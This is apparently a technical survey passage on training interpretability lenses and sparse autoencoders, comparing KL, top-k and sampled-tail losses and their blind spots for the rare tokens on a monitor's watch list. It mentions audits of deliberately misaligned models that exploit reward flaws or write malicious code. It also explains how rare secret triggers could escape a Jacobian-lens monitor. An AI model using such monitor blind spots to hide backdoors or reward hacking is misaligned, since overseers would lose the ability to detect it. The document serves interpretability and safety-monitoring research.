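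Forward KL explains much of this improvement. If the lens had a separate offset for each token's logit, the gradient for that offset would be the average of q(v) − p(v). Training would settle only when this average was zero, so the lens's average probability for each token would equal the model's. But in the largest GPT-2, the tuned lens's offset b has only 1,600 entries for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so training can eliminate only certain weighted combinations of the differences between these averages.

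A low overall bias can therefore hide large errors on rare tokens. Suppose 1,000 tokens each have an average frequency of one in a million, and a lens gives each of them, on average, a thousandth of that probability. If the lens spreads the missing probability proportionally over the other tokens, its bias is only about 0.0085 bits, close to the 0.0068 bits that Belrose and colleagues measured between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model.

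Lenses also transferred well to fine-tuned models. The researchers applied a lens trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, and compared it with a lens trained on Vicuna. The transferred lens's KL was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher on general text and not significantly different on a set of assistant conversations. These results are also averages, so a change that affects only a few unusual prompts might not show up in them.

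### Whether it relies on the same information as the model

A lens can predict the output well by using information that the model ignores. Belrose and colleagues tested for this with causal basis extraction, which searches for the direction in the activation whose removal changes the lens's output the most. The method removes a direction by replacing the activation's component along it with the average over the dataset, and measures the change as the KL divergence from the original output to the new one. It then repeats the search among directions orthogonal to those already found.

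The researchers next removed the same directions from the model's own activations and let the remaining layers run. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. They found no direction that strongly affected the lens but had little effect on the model. But the model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens. Removing even the least influential directions changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

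Another test checked whether the lens and the model respond to a change in the same way. The researchers took the lens's ten most influential directions and replaced the activation's components along them with those from a different text. They recorded the resulting changes in log-probability, s(v) for the lens and r(v) for the model, and subtracted the weighted average from each. The alignment between them is

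Σ w(v)s(v)r(v) / √[Σ w(v)s(v)² · Σ w(v)r(v)²],

where the weight w(v) is the model's original probability for the token. It equals 1 when the two sets of changes are proportional. In Pythia 160M, alignment was higher at later layers, and it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

These results are good evidence that the tuned lens draws on features the model uses for its main predictions. They provide little evidence about rare outputs, because the weights w(v) are designed to reduce the influence of rare tokens and the KL in causal basis extraction also weights each token by its original probability.

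### The "skipping ahead" objection

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) raised the main objection to the tuned lens, after comparing lenses on prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) reports that, in this comparison, the tuned lens often showed the answer without the intermediate concept. Barez and colleagues add that it does this more than the logit lens.

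This behavior is unsurprising given the loss. Suppose we ask a model how many chambers are in the organ that pumps blood. The model may represent "heart" in its middle layers before it arrives at "four". If its final distribution gives "four" a probability of 0.9 and "heart" 0.0001, a lens that matches this distribution has a loss of zero. A lens that moves 0.3 of the probability from "four" to "heart" has a forward KL of 0.36 nats, even if it describes the middle layer better. Its reverse KL is even higher, at 2.16 nats. Changing the direction of the KL doesn't solve the problem, because the target leaves out the intermediate step.

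The translator might even produce the answer before the model does. If activations that encode "heart" and "chambers" usually lead to "four", the translator can learn to map those activations directly to "four". An affine map can learn only simple shortcuts like this, but they may be enough to hide an intermediate step.

The same reasoning applies to content that later layers suppress. Training with forward KL moves a lens's predictions toward each token's average final probability over the contexts that share an activation. If later layers always suppress a word, this average is close to zero, even if the activation clearly encodes the word. The lens is therefore suitable for predicting a model's next token, but not for finding content that the model represents without outputting it.

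Real tuned lenses sometimes reveal suppressed content, though. Belrose and colleagues gave models worked examples with wrong answers, followed by a new question. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, the tuned lens's answers were most accurate at an intermediate layer, and accuracy fell to chance by the final layer. The lens therefore revealed better answers that later layers overrode. This may be because the translators were trained on ordinary text, where later layers seldom override a good prediction. Training on many prompts with wrong examples might have made the lens reproduce the final answer instead.

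### Where tuning helped little

The choice of training data also mattered in an informal experiment with CODI, a method that makes a language model reason in a short series of internal vectors instead of written words. In one arithmetic problem, the logit lens showed the intermediate values 8 and 16. A tuned lens trained on ordinary text tokens also showed 10, the experiment's listed final answer. The correct answer was 24, so this example can't show that the tuned lens found the right result. But over a larger set of problems, the same tuned lens detected the listed final answer more often than the logit lens did. Translators trained directly on CODI's internal vectors did worse, and their outputs seemed to mirror the final layer.

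Tuning was less useful for images. Many models that accept images convert each image patch into a vector, called a visual token, and feed it to a language model. *LatentLens* (2026) tested whether different lenses could describe these visual tokens in words. The researchers used GPT-5 to judge whether any of a lens's top five words related to the image patch. They followed the 2023 recipe as closely as they could and trained the translators only on visual tokens. They also tested their own method, LatentLens, which trains no translator and instead searches a large collection of activations from short phrases for the most similar ones.

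| Language model and image encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B and SigLIP | 7.1% | 8.9% | 62.3% |
| LLaMA3-8B and DINOv2 | 7.2% | 6.4% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2-7B and SigLIP | 10.8% | 7.4% | 74.3% |
| OLMo-7B and CLIP | 34.3% | 25.2% | 72.3% |

The tuned lens was better than the logit lens for only one of the four pairs, and by less than two percentage points. For the pair OLMo-7B and CLIP, tuning helped at early layers but reduced the share of interpretable tokens by 31 to 44 percentage points at layers 24 to 31.

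A poor target could explain this result. A language model normally learns to predict text, so its next-token distribution at the position of an image patch may have little to do with the image, in which case matching it more closely wouldn't help a lens describe the patch. Too little training data may also have contributed. The researchers used about 1.15 million visual tokens to train translators with at least 12.8 million parameters each, compared with 66 million text tokens in the original recipe.

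*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies whether open models can help explain closed ones, repeated part of its analysis with tuned lenses on 100 yes-or-no questions. The tuned lenses didn't appear to change the results much, although the researchers used only one random seed.

### Regression onto the final activation

Another way to train a translator is to match the model's final activation instead of its final distribution. Din and colleagues proposed a lens of this kind at about the same time as the tuned lens. It minimizes the squared error

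average of ‖h_final − (Ah + b)‖²,

which has an exact solution. The best matrix is A = Cov(h_final, h) Cov(h)⁻¹, where Cov denotes a covariance matrix. Fitting the lens therefore requires no gradient descent and no scoring of the vocabulary.

Regression has the drawback of averaging activations rather than probabilities. When several contexts share an intermediate activation but lead to different final activations, the best prediction under squared error is the mean of those final activations. Because the unembedding is linear, this mean gives the mean of the logits if the final normalization rescales all of these vectors by about the same factor. Applying softmax to the mean logits gives the normalized geometric mean of the contexts' output distributions, which is the same result that reverse KL produces.

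Regression should therefore have the same weakness as reverse KL for occasional outputs. In the earlier example of a token that is likely in only one of 100 contexts, the regression lens would give the token a probability of about 0.0000011, while a forward KL lens would give it 0.002. These values are calculated, not measured, and the normalization could change the size of the effect in a real model. Regression also has the skipping-ahead problem, because its target still comes from the end of the network.

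### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed the Jacobian lens as an alternative that doesn't learn to predict anything. It measures how small changes to an activation affect the model's final activations. A Jacobian is a table of these sensitivities, with one entry for each pair of input and output dimensions. The lens averages it over many prompts, over positions t, and over the current and later positions t′:

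J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t), with t′ ≥ t.

The lens reads an activation h as softmax(W · norm(Jh)). Replacing J with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. For each prompt, fitting J takes one forward pass, plus one backward pass for each dimension of the residual stream. Petrowitsch and colleagues report that Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts.

The Jacobian lens differs most clearly from a trained lens when two features usually occur together but later layers use only one of them. A tuned lens or a regression lens can use either feature to predict the output. The Jacobian lens gives no weight to the unused feature, because changing it has no effect on the output. The Jacobian lens also includes later positions in its average, so it can pick up concepts that may influence what the model writes several words later.

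This makes the Jacobian lens attractive for finding things a model isn't about to say. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe two examples from Gurnee and colleagues' audits of deliberately misaligned models. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward system, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model disposed to write malicious code.

Its outputs add up to one, but they aren't forecasts of the next token. *Silent Alarm* (2026) describes them as showing what the model could put into words. A monitor therefore can't read a value of 0.05 as a 5 percent chance of an output, though it could with a well-calibrated tuned lens. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) cautions that these readouts are not evidence that the model uses the information. The sensitivities in J are causal, but they are averages from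 other prompts and may not hold for a particular one.

Two mathematical analyses disagree about what the average Jacobian represents. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove that if activations follow a normal distribution, the average Jacobian is exactly the best least-squares matrix for predicting the average of the current and future final activations. In that case, the Jacobian lens would be a regression lens whose target includes future activations.

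A one-dimensional example shows why the normal distribution matters. Suppose the input is h and the output is h³, so the slope at h is 3h². If h has a standard normal distribution, the average slope and the slope of the least-squares line are both 3. If h is always close to either 1 or −1, the average slope is still about 3, but the least-squares line has a slope of about 1.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, reject the regression account because real activations are far from normally distributed, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues include an error term for this non-normality and find that the error in Qwen3-8B is larger at layers further from the output. The regression account therefore seems most useful near the end of the network, where lenses are least informative.

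Ostrow and colleagues instead ask which directions survive the averaging. They show that the strength with which J transmits a direction v is a product of three factors:

‖Jv‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v).

Here a(v) is the average size of the direction's effect on the final activations. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistent the effect is across later positions (ρ_τ) and across contexts (ρ_c). A direction that pushes the output one way in half of all contexts and equally far the other way in the rest has a ρ_c of zero, so the lens can't detect it. In small transformers trained on artificial processes, these factors correctly predicted the lens's ranking of the hidden variables in nearly every training run.

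A concept such as "trick" probably affects the output in similar ways in many ordinary contexts, so the Jacobian lens can detect it even when the model is using it for an unusual purpose. But if a direction affects the output only after a secret trigger that appears in one context out of a million, averaging over contexts shrinks its effect by a factor of a million. The lens would probably miss it unless the activation along that direction was extremely large. The Jacobian lens can also miss content that later layers always cancel out, just as the tuned lens does, because that content has little effect on the output.

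Intermediate concepts also may not be separable from next-token prediction. Yan and colleagues counted how often a known intermediate concept appeared among the Jacobian lens's top ten tokens, over all layers and positions. It appeared an average of 18.7 times per prompt across six tasks. They then removed each position's effect on its own final activation, which mostly concerns the next token. If the two kinds of information were separate, this should have left the intermediate concepts intact, but the count fell to 15.0. Keeping only the 20 percent of position pairs with the strongest effects raised it to 22.1. They describe the work as still in progress.

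Barez and colleagues note that the lens shows only single tokens, so if it shows "photo", a reader can't tell whether the model is representing photographs or the start of "photoperiodism". They also note that it works best in the middle of the network, from about 38 to 92 percent of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. Earlier layers give noisy results, and later ones mostly repeat the output.

A newer version, the J++-lens by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, reintroduces limited training. As Petrowitsch and colleagues explain, it sorts activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each one, and combines the eight averages with learned weights. Training selects the weights that best reveal the intermediate step in labelled tasks, such as "heart" in the question about chambers. This objective targets the intermediate content, which the tuned lens's loss leaves out, but writing the labels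 requires knowing the correct intermediate steps in advance.

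## Top-k losses and sampled tails

Scoring the whole vocabulary for every lens takes so much memory that researchers often score only some tokens. The simplest shortcut compares the lens and the model on the model's k most probable tokens and ignores the rest, which include most of a typical watch list. Other methods keep the total probability of the remaining tokens or estimate their contribution to the loss from a random sample.

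### The cost of scoring the whole vocabulary

According to Pettyjohn and colleagues, one lens's logits take 4.19 GB in 32-bit precision for 8,192 positions and a vocabulary of about 128,000. All the lenses can share the model's own distribution, but each needs its own logits. OmniLens, the framework Pettyjohn's group released in August 2026, reads attention and MLP layers as well as the residual stream, and uses 194 lenses for LLaMA-3-8B. Training these lenses with full KL on a 40 GB GPU worked for sequences of 2,048 tokens but ran out of memory at 4,096.

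The translators' parameters also take up memory. For the 482 lenses on LLaMA-3.3-70B, unrestricted translators would need about 388 GB for their weights, gradients and optimizer state. Limiting them to rank 64 reduced this to 6.1 GB, and full KL then still fit at the batch size the researchers used. Training took the equivalent of about 20 hours on one four-GPU machine for the 8B model and 360 hours for the 70B model. The researchers also ran eight training steps on a 405B model with 96 GPUs, which shows that the code runs at that scale but not how good the lenses would be.

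Ordinary distillation often has a storage problem too, because researchers run the teacher once and save its probabilities. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that saving every probability for a trillion tokens of text would take 128 petabytes with Llama 3's vocabulary. This is one reason top-k losses are common in distillation. A lens doesn't have this problem if the model runs alongside it during training.

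You can also save memory without changing the loss. *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026) describes a method that calculates the student's logits in small blocks, discards each block after use, and recalculates it when needed. The full table of logits is never in memory, but the method still has to score every token.

### Splitting the KL into three parts

Let a be the total probability that the model gives to the head, and b the total that the lens gives to the same tokens. Rescaling P and Q to sum to one over the head gives P_head and Q_head, so a head token has P(v) = a·P_head(v) and Q(v) = b·Q_head(v). Its log-ratio is then

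ln[P(v)/Q(v)] = ln(a/b) + ln[P_head(v)/Q_head(v)].

The same holds for tail tokens, with 1 − a and 1 − b as the totals. Averaging over tokens drawn from P gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

D(P‖Q) = [a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))] + a·D(P_head‖Q_head) + (1 − a)·D(P_tail‖Q_tail).

The part in brackets is the KL between the two pairs of totals. The other terms measure how well the lens divides probability within the head and within the tail.

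In the soup example, the probabilities are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 under the model and 0.70, 0.299 and 0.001 under the lens. With k = 2, only "poisoned" is left in the tail.

| Part of the forward KL | Nats |
|---|---|
| Head and tail totals | 0.148 |
| Within the head | 0.003 |
| Within the tail | 0 |
| Total | 0.151 |

### What the top-k loss leaves out

The top-k loss is D(P_head‖Q_head). In the soup example it is 0.003 nats, about 2 percent of the full KL, even though the lens gives "poisoned" a fiftieth of the probability it should have. The loss also omits the factor a, so it gives a context the same weight whether the head holds half the probability or nearly all of it.

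The gradient is Q_head(v) − P_head(v) for a head token and zero for a tail token. Here the loss pushes the logit of "hot" up by 0.036 and the logit of "cold" down by the same amount. It doesn't change the logit of "poisoned", but because "hot" is more probable than "cold", the softmax total grows and the probability of "poisoned" falls a little further. Full forward KL would push the logit of "poisoned" up by 0.049.

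Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, show that a student can have zero top-k loss whatever total probability it gives the tail. In their example, a teacher puts 0.20 of its probability outside its top four tokens. If a student starts with the same distribution and its logits for those four tokens are all lowered by ln 6, its tail probability triples to 0.60. The ratios among the four tokens' probabilities don't change, so the top-4 loss stays at zero while the full KL rises to 0.335 nats.

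They then trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate an 8-billion-parameter one with k = 256. With the top-k loss, the average gap between the student's and teacher's total tail probability rose from 0.028 to 0.057 over 500 steps, while full KL reduced it slightly. The extra probability went mostly to common word fragments such as "re" and "un". Adding an ordinary next-token loss on the text cut the difference between the two methods to about a quarter.

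A lens uses the same translator at every position, which should limit this drift, because a change that the top-k loss misses at one position will usually affect the head at another. Khanbayov and Kurban estimate that with k = 64 and activations of 2,048 entries, about 33 positions are enough for a change in any direction to be detected at one or more of them. A token that is in the tail in one context can also be in the head in another, where the loss does train it. But the loss does not directly train a watch-list token that never reaches the head in the training text.

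In principle, a large enough k would make a top-k loss determine the tail too. If a model's final activation has d entries and we know its unembedding, we can generally calculate the relative probabilities of all tokens from those of d + 1 tokens. Khanbayov and Kurban confirmed this on seven models. A lens uses the same unembedding as its model, so matching d + 1 head tokens exactly would force it to match the tail. That means 769 tokens for the smallest GPT-2 and 4,097 for LLaMA-3-8B. We can conclude little from this about a lens that matches the head only approximately.

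In their experiments, the harm from a top-k loss varied with the training text. On fixed text, raising k from 64 to 1,024 reduced one student's full KL by only about 11 percent, and two Qwen students predicted text slightly better after top-1,024 training than after full-vocabulary training. Top-k losses did much more harm when students trained on their own text. Where the teacher was uncertain, full KL was 4.03 with a top-100 loss and 0.59 with the whole vocabulary. A lens trains on fixed text, so the milder results are probably the better guide to its average error.

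A top-k loss can miss an important token even when the top k tokens hold almost all the probability. In *When Top-K Misses the Decision*, Shen, Chen and Mao (2026) trained a student model with two teachers, one for calling software tools and one for answering directly. The answering teacher gave the marker that opens a tool call an average probability of 0.00000006. This teacher's top 32 tokens held 99.99 percent of the probability but included the marker in only 0.4 percent of 500 prompts. The student gave the marker too much probability, and the top-k loss couldn't correct the error.

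Adding the marker to the scored tokens at every position reduced unnecessary tool calls from 14.2 to 3.7 percent, while adding a different token of similar probability changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Adding the marker also made the model miss more necessary calls. Shen and colleagues found that the marker was always among the scored tokens when they scored the student's top 32 tokens together with the teacher's. In a lens, this would catch false alarms, but not tokens to which the lens wrongly assigns low probability.

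Papers also use "top-k" for a different loss. Anshumann and colleagues leave the probabilities unscaled and sum P(v) ln[P(v)/Q(v)] over the head. The student can lower this sum by moving probability from the tail to the head, so the loss pushes the probability of every tail token toward zero. With k = 12, a 300-million-parameter student predicted text worse than one trained without a teacher. For a lens that has to reveal improbable tokens, this loss is worse than one that ignores the tail.

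### One bucket for everything else

A simple fix is to treat the whole tail as a single extra token, which Anshumann and colleagues call a "ghost token". The loss then compares k + 1 probabilities and drops only the chain-rule term for differences within the tail. That term is never negative, so the loss never exceeds the full KL. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) uses the same decomposition for forward KL, and *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) presents it alongside the renormalized top-k loss.

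In *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation*, Huang and Wei (2026) tested a reverse KL version on students that trained on their own text. With a renormalized top-16 loss, the tail total rose steadily in all three student–teacher pairs. In one pair, accuracy on a mathematics test fell from above 70 percent to below 20 percent as the tail total approached 0.7. Adding the bucket raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 2.4 to 8.1 percentage points. The benefit may be smaller for a lens because, unlike these students, it can't drift into text that the teacher handles badly.

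The bucket constrains only the tail's total probability. Suppose the model and the lens both assign the tail 0.05, but "poisoned" has a probability of 0.001 under the model and 0.000001 under the lens. The bucket's term in the loss is zero because the totals match. The table below gives the push on the logit of "poisoned" under each loss.

| Loss | Push on a tail token | Push on "poisoned" |
|---|---|---|
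| Full forward KL | p(v) − q(v) | up, 0.001 |
| Top-k, rescaled | 0 | none |
| Top-k, unscaled | −a·q(v) | down, 0.00000095 |
| Top-k with a bucket | q(v)[(1 − a)/(1 − b) − 1] | none |

If the lens's tail total is too low, the bucket pushes up each tail token in proportion to the probability the lens already gives it, so a common word fragment gets most of the push and a token the lens has nearly eliminated gets almost none. In experiments by Anshumann and colleagues, an unscaled top-50 loss closed 5 percent of the gap between training on text alone and full distillation, and adding the bucket raised this to 59 percent. They attribute the remaining gap to the lack of information about individual tail tokens. *ReTaCo* (2026) addresses this by combining a bucket with a sampled reverse KL loss.

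### Sampling the tail

Keeping the top k tokens approximates a single distribution as closely as any k tokens can. But the error is always in the same direction, so averaging over many positions doesn't remove it. A random sample is less accurate at each position, but its errors cancel out over many positions.

In random-sampling distillation, Anshumann and colleagues drew tokens from the teacher's distribution and used their frequencies as the target. Fifty draws gave about 12 distinct tokens per position. For a 300-million-parameter student, this matched full distillation on text prediction. The angle between its gradient and the full-distillation gradient was 4 degrees, compared with 58 degrees for their top-12 loss and 30 degrees for top-300. Drawing tokens uniformly from the vocabulary instead made training diverge because the estimates were too noisy.

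OmniLens combines an exact head with a sampled tail. It draws n tokens t₁, …, tₙ from a proposal R, a distribution over the tail that the user can choose, and calculates

Σ_head P(v) ln[P(v)/Q(v)] + (1/n) Σᵢ [P(tᵢ)/R(tᵢ)] ln[P(tᵢ)/Q(tᵢ)].

A token that R draws ten times as often as another proposal would counts a tenth as much each time. In the average over draws, R cancels:

Σ_tail R(v) · [P(v)/R(v)] · ln[P(v)/Q(v)] = Σ_tail P(v) ln[P(v)/Q(v)].

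Adding the exact head gives the full forward KL, so the estimate is unbiased as long as R can draw every tail token. Its gradient is also unbiased, because P and R don't depend on the lens's parameters. The training step can still be biased, because gradient clipping and optimizers such as Adam transform the gradient nonlinearly.

The proof also requires Q(v) to be the lens's true probability, and calculating that requires the sum of the exponentiated logits over the whole vocabulary. OmniLens calculates this sum exactly and then keeps only the selected logits. By default, R is P rescaled over the tail, which gives every draw the same weight of 1 − a. The gradient for a tail token's logit is then

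q(v) − (1 − a) · (number of times v was drawn) / n.

Each tail token gets a small downward push at every position and a much larger upward push whenever the sample includes it. On average, these pushes add up to q(v) − p(v), the gradient of full forward KL.

*ResOPD* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce the noise further. It studies reverse KL with an exact head and one token sampled from the student. When this token falls in the tail, which happened 460 to 470 times in a 30,000-token answer, it must supply the whole tail's correction. *ResOPD* therefore applies the bucket's gradient at every position and uses the sampled token only to correct what the bucket misses. With k = 4, this reduced the gradient's variance by 52 to 75 percent relative to the sampled token alone. OmniLens draws hundreds of tail tokens per position, so its total tail gradient should be steadier, although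 the gradient on any one rare token still comes in bursts.

*Distillation with Errors* (Zhang and Li, 2026) samples the gradient instead of the target. The method pairs tokens that need an upward push with tokens that need a downward one, and draws both in proportion to the size of the push. With 16 draws per position, the error in the gradient for the student's activations was 63.5 percent lower than with ordinary importance sampling. Training took 10 to 16 percent less time than full distillation and gave almost the same KL. But the method would also rarely draw an underestimated token with a target probability of 0.000001, because the push on it is small.

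### Results on GPT-2 Small

Pettyjohn and colleagues compared the losses on the smallest GPT-2, training one rank-64 lens per layer for 1,000 steps. Each approximation scored 512 tokens per position. The sampled-tail version used 256 head tokens and 256 sampled from the tail, while pure sampling drew all 512 from P. The KL values below measure how far each trained lens's output was from the model's, and the early-layer values are averages over the first four layers.

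| Training loss | Final-layer KL | Early-layer KL | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full KL | 0.043 | 1.019 | 16.3 GB |
| Top-k | 0.050 | 1.631 | 4.8 GB |
| Exact head and sampled tail | 0.067 | 1.062 | 8.2 GB |
| Pure sampling | 0.194 | 1.334 | 8.2 GB |

Top-k came closer to full KL than the sampled tail did at the final layer, but its early-layer KL was 60 percent higher than that of full KL, while the sampled tail's was 4 percent higher. The sampled tail's disadvantage at the final layer is less certain. When the researchers repeated training with 1,024 scored tokens and three random seeds, its final-layer KL ranged from 0.045 to 0.067, while top-k stayed near 0.046. The early-layer difference held across seeds and at all nine translator ranks they tried.

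The top-k loss still gave an early-layer KL of 1.413 with k = 1,024, which is above this model's threshold of 769. Matching enough head tokens exactly would have determined the tail, but a limited lens on an early layer can't do that.

Top-k lenses also ranked tokens poorly in the early layers. The researchers compared each lens's ranking with that of an unrestricted lens trained on full KL, using the tokens in either lens's top 100. Kendall's correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. It was −0.077 for a top-512 lens and 0.243 for a lens with 512 head tokens and 512 tail draws, which had twice as many scored tokens. A rank-64 lens trained on full KL reached 0.335. One possible explanation is that tail tokens, whose scores the top-k loss doesn't keep low, rose into the lens's top 100, where they would cause false alarms in a monitor.

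In a separate check with an artificial 200-token vocabulary, the top-k gradient had a relative error of 63 percent compared with the exact gradient. The average of 4,000 sampled-tail gradients was within 0.2 percent of the exact gradient. This confirms that top-k optimizes a different objective, but the 63 percent figure applies only to this example.

With pure sampling, final-layer KL rose from 0.194 with 512 draws to 0.656 with 1,024 and 1.073 with 1,536, even though more draws should reduce the noise. With 1,536 draws, even the training loss increased between steps 500 and 1,000. Pettyjohn and colleagues conclude only that their training settings became unstable as the number of draws grew. Anshumann and colleagues didn't have this problem and got slightly better results with more tokens, so the instability doesn't seem to be a general property of sampling.

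The memory savings also depend on the implementation. Each position needs different rows of the unembedding, and copying those rows before multiplying can take far more memory than scoring the whole vocabulary. With 8,192 positions, 512 selected tokens per position and activations of 4,096 entries, a simple implementation that copied the rows needed 68.9 GB, compared with 4.33 GB for the full vocabulary. Custom GPU code that never stores the copies needed 0.15 GB.

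Top-k's memory advantage over the sampled tail disappeared on LLaMA-3-8B, where both needed about 32 GB with 4,096-token sequences. The researchers use the sampled tail by default in their detection and intervention studies. They recommend top-k mainly when memory or speed is the limiting factor and the later layers matter most.

### How often a rare token is drawn

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.000001 at every position and the tail holds 2 percent of the total probability, which is close to what Khanbayov and Kurban measured beyond the top 256 tokens of Llama-3.1-8B. Each tail draw then has a 1 in 20,000 chance of selecting the token. The table shows how often the token would appear in a training step with 262,144 positions, the batch size Pettyjohn and colleagues used for GPT-2.

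| Training signal | One appearance per | Appearances per step |
|---|---|---|
| The actual next token | 1,000,000 positions | 0.26 |
| 512 draws from P | about 1,950 positions | about 130 |
| 256 tail draws | about 78 positions | about 3,400 |
| Full KL | every position | 262,144 |

With 3,400 appearances per step, the token's total upward push varies randomly by less than 2 percent. The noise is much larger for a context that occurs only once in the training text. The tail sample then has only a 1.3 percent chance of including the token, so the lens will probably receive no information that the model gave the token any probability.

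If the token is instead nearly certain in one context out of a million, it is in the head in those contexts, and OmniLens scores it exactly. But such contexts appear only about 260 times in the whole run, and a better sample of the vocabulary doesn't make them more frequent.

A monitor's designers could choose a proposal that draws watch-list tokens more often. For example, R could draw from a list of 100 tokens 10 percent of the time and use the default tail distribution otherwise. The token with a probability of 0.000001 would then appear about 21 times as often, and each appearance would count about a twenty-first as much. This would make the token's training signal less noisy without changing the objective. If the lens made the token a thousand times too unlikely, the error would still add only 0.000007 nats to the loss.

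Adding the 100 tokens to the exactly scored head would remove their sampling noise for a modest amount of extra compute. It wouldn't increase their weight in the loss either, so training would still do little to make a lens with limited capacity accurate on them. Improving that accuracy requires a loss that explicitly gives them more weight.

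## Sparse autoencoders and transcoders: matching activations or matching outputs

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders produce vectors, whereas a lens produces a distribution over the vocabulary. An activation loss can be computed directly from those vectors. Computing an output loss requires putting each vector back into the model and running the remaining layers to get a next-token distribution, which takes several times as much compute. The choice of loss also affects which information the readout keeps.

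### The standard activation losses

The sparsity penalty in the usual SAE loss, ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, also makes the active features weaker than an accurate reconstruction requires. Researchers call this shrinkage. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid it by keeping only the k strongest features and setting the rest to zero. Their TopK SAE then needs no sparsity penalty and trains on squared error alone. (This k counts features, while the k in a top-k loss counts tokens.)

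For a transcoder T on an MLP layer with input x, the corresponding loss is ‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁. Training usually fits each layer separately, on inputs recorded from the unmodified model. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) does this for the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B, with TopK transcoders. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) does it for an image generator, and divides each layer's squared error by the variance of that layer's output. The generator's layer outputs differ by an order of magnitude, so without this step the same sparsity penalty would constrain some layers much more than others.

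Activation losses are popular partly because they need less compute. Researchers can run the language model only up to the layer they want, store the activations, shuffle them, and train many SAEs on the same data. An output loss rules out all of these savings. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, gives the example of training six SAEs on a middle layer. The extra forward and backward passes multiply the compute for running the language model by four, running it to the last layer doubles that, and running it separately for each SAE multiplies it by six, for a total increase of up to 48 times.

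### Why squared error can be a poor guide to the output

Let Δ(v) be the change in token v's logit when a reconstruction replaces the original activation. The forward KL between the original and new distributions is exactly

D(P‖Q) = ln Σ P(v)e^Δ(v) − Σ P(v)Δ(v).

For small changes, this is approximately half the variance of Δ over tokens drawn from P:

D(P‖Q) ≈ ½ Σ P(v)[Δ(v) − Δ̄]², where Δ̄ = Σ P(v)Δ(v).

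The KL therefore depends on how unevenly an error moves the logits and how probable the affected tokens are, whereas squared error on the activation depends on neither.

Suppose an SAE has room for only one more feature, and there are two candidate directions. The activation's component along direction A has a mean square of 9, and each unit of it raises one token's logit by 0.01. The component along direction B has a mean square of 1, but each unit raises the same logit by 0.5. If the token has a probability of 0.25, leaving out each direction increases the loss as follows.

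| Direction left out | Squared error | KL, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.00008 |
| B | 1 | 0.023 |

Squared error favors keeping A, while an output loss favors keeping B by a factor of almost 300.

An output loss doesn't always favor keeping B, though. If B affects only a token with a probability of 0.000001, leaving it out adds about 0.0000001 nats to the output loss, which is less than leaving out A would add. Both losses would then favor keeping A.

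### The bound on KL and its limits

Squared error on the logits does put a ceiling on the KL:

D(P‖Q) ≤ ½‖Δ‖².

*Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) derives this bound for small logit changes and uses it to justify replacing a compute-intensive KL penalty with squared error on SAE features when fine-tuning a model on human preferences. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) proves a tighter version, with ¼ in place of ½, that holds for logit changes of any size. So if a readout's logit errors shrink to zero, its KL must too.

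For errors of a realistic size, the ceiling can be far too high to be useful.

| Change to the logits | Ceiling, ½‖Δ‖² | Actual KL |
|---|---|---|
| Raise all 50,257 logits in GPT-2's vocabulary by 1 | 25,129 | 0 |
| Lower the logit of a token with probability 0.05 by 4 | 8 | 0.150 |
| Lower the logit of a token with probability 0.000001 by 4 | 8 | 0.000003 |

Softmax ignores a constant added to every logit, so the KL in the first row is zero. *Dynamics of Protected State Evolution* (2026) notes that logit changes on rare tokens can produce an arbitrarily small KL even after the average change is subtracted, and the third row is an example. *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?* (2026) adds a second upper bound on the KL, the difference between the largest and smallest logit change. This bound is correctly zero in the first row and is tighter than the quadratic bound when errors are large, but it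 is still 4 nats in the other two rows.

The bound also doesn't let you infer small logit errors from a small KL. In the third row, the token's probability is about 55 times too low, yet the KL is near zero. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) points out that this inference requires a minimum probability for every token. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, that minimum is too small to be useful, because most tokens are extremely improbable in any given context. A low output loss therefore doesn't guarantee accurate logits for the tokens on a watch list.

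How activation error translates into logit error also depends on the layer. Yin and colleagues compare activations at the final layer, where a fixed matrix turns differences in activations into differences in logits. Their bound on the KL is M²/2 times the squared difference in activations, where M is an upper bound on how much the matrix can stretch a vector. For an SAE in the middle of a model, the remaining layers replace that matrix. They stretch some directions far more than others, and M has to be large enough for the direction they stretch most.

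### The errors that trained SAEs make

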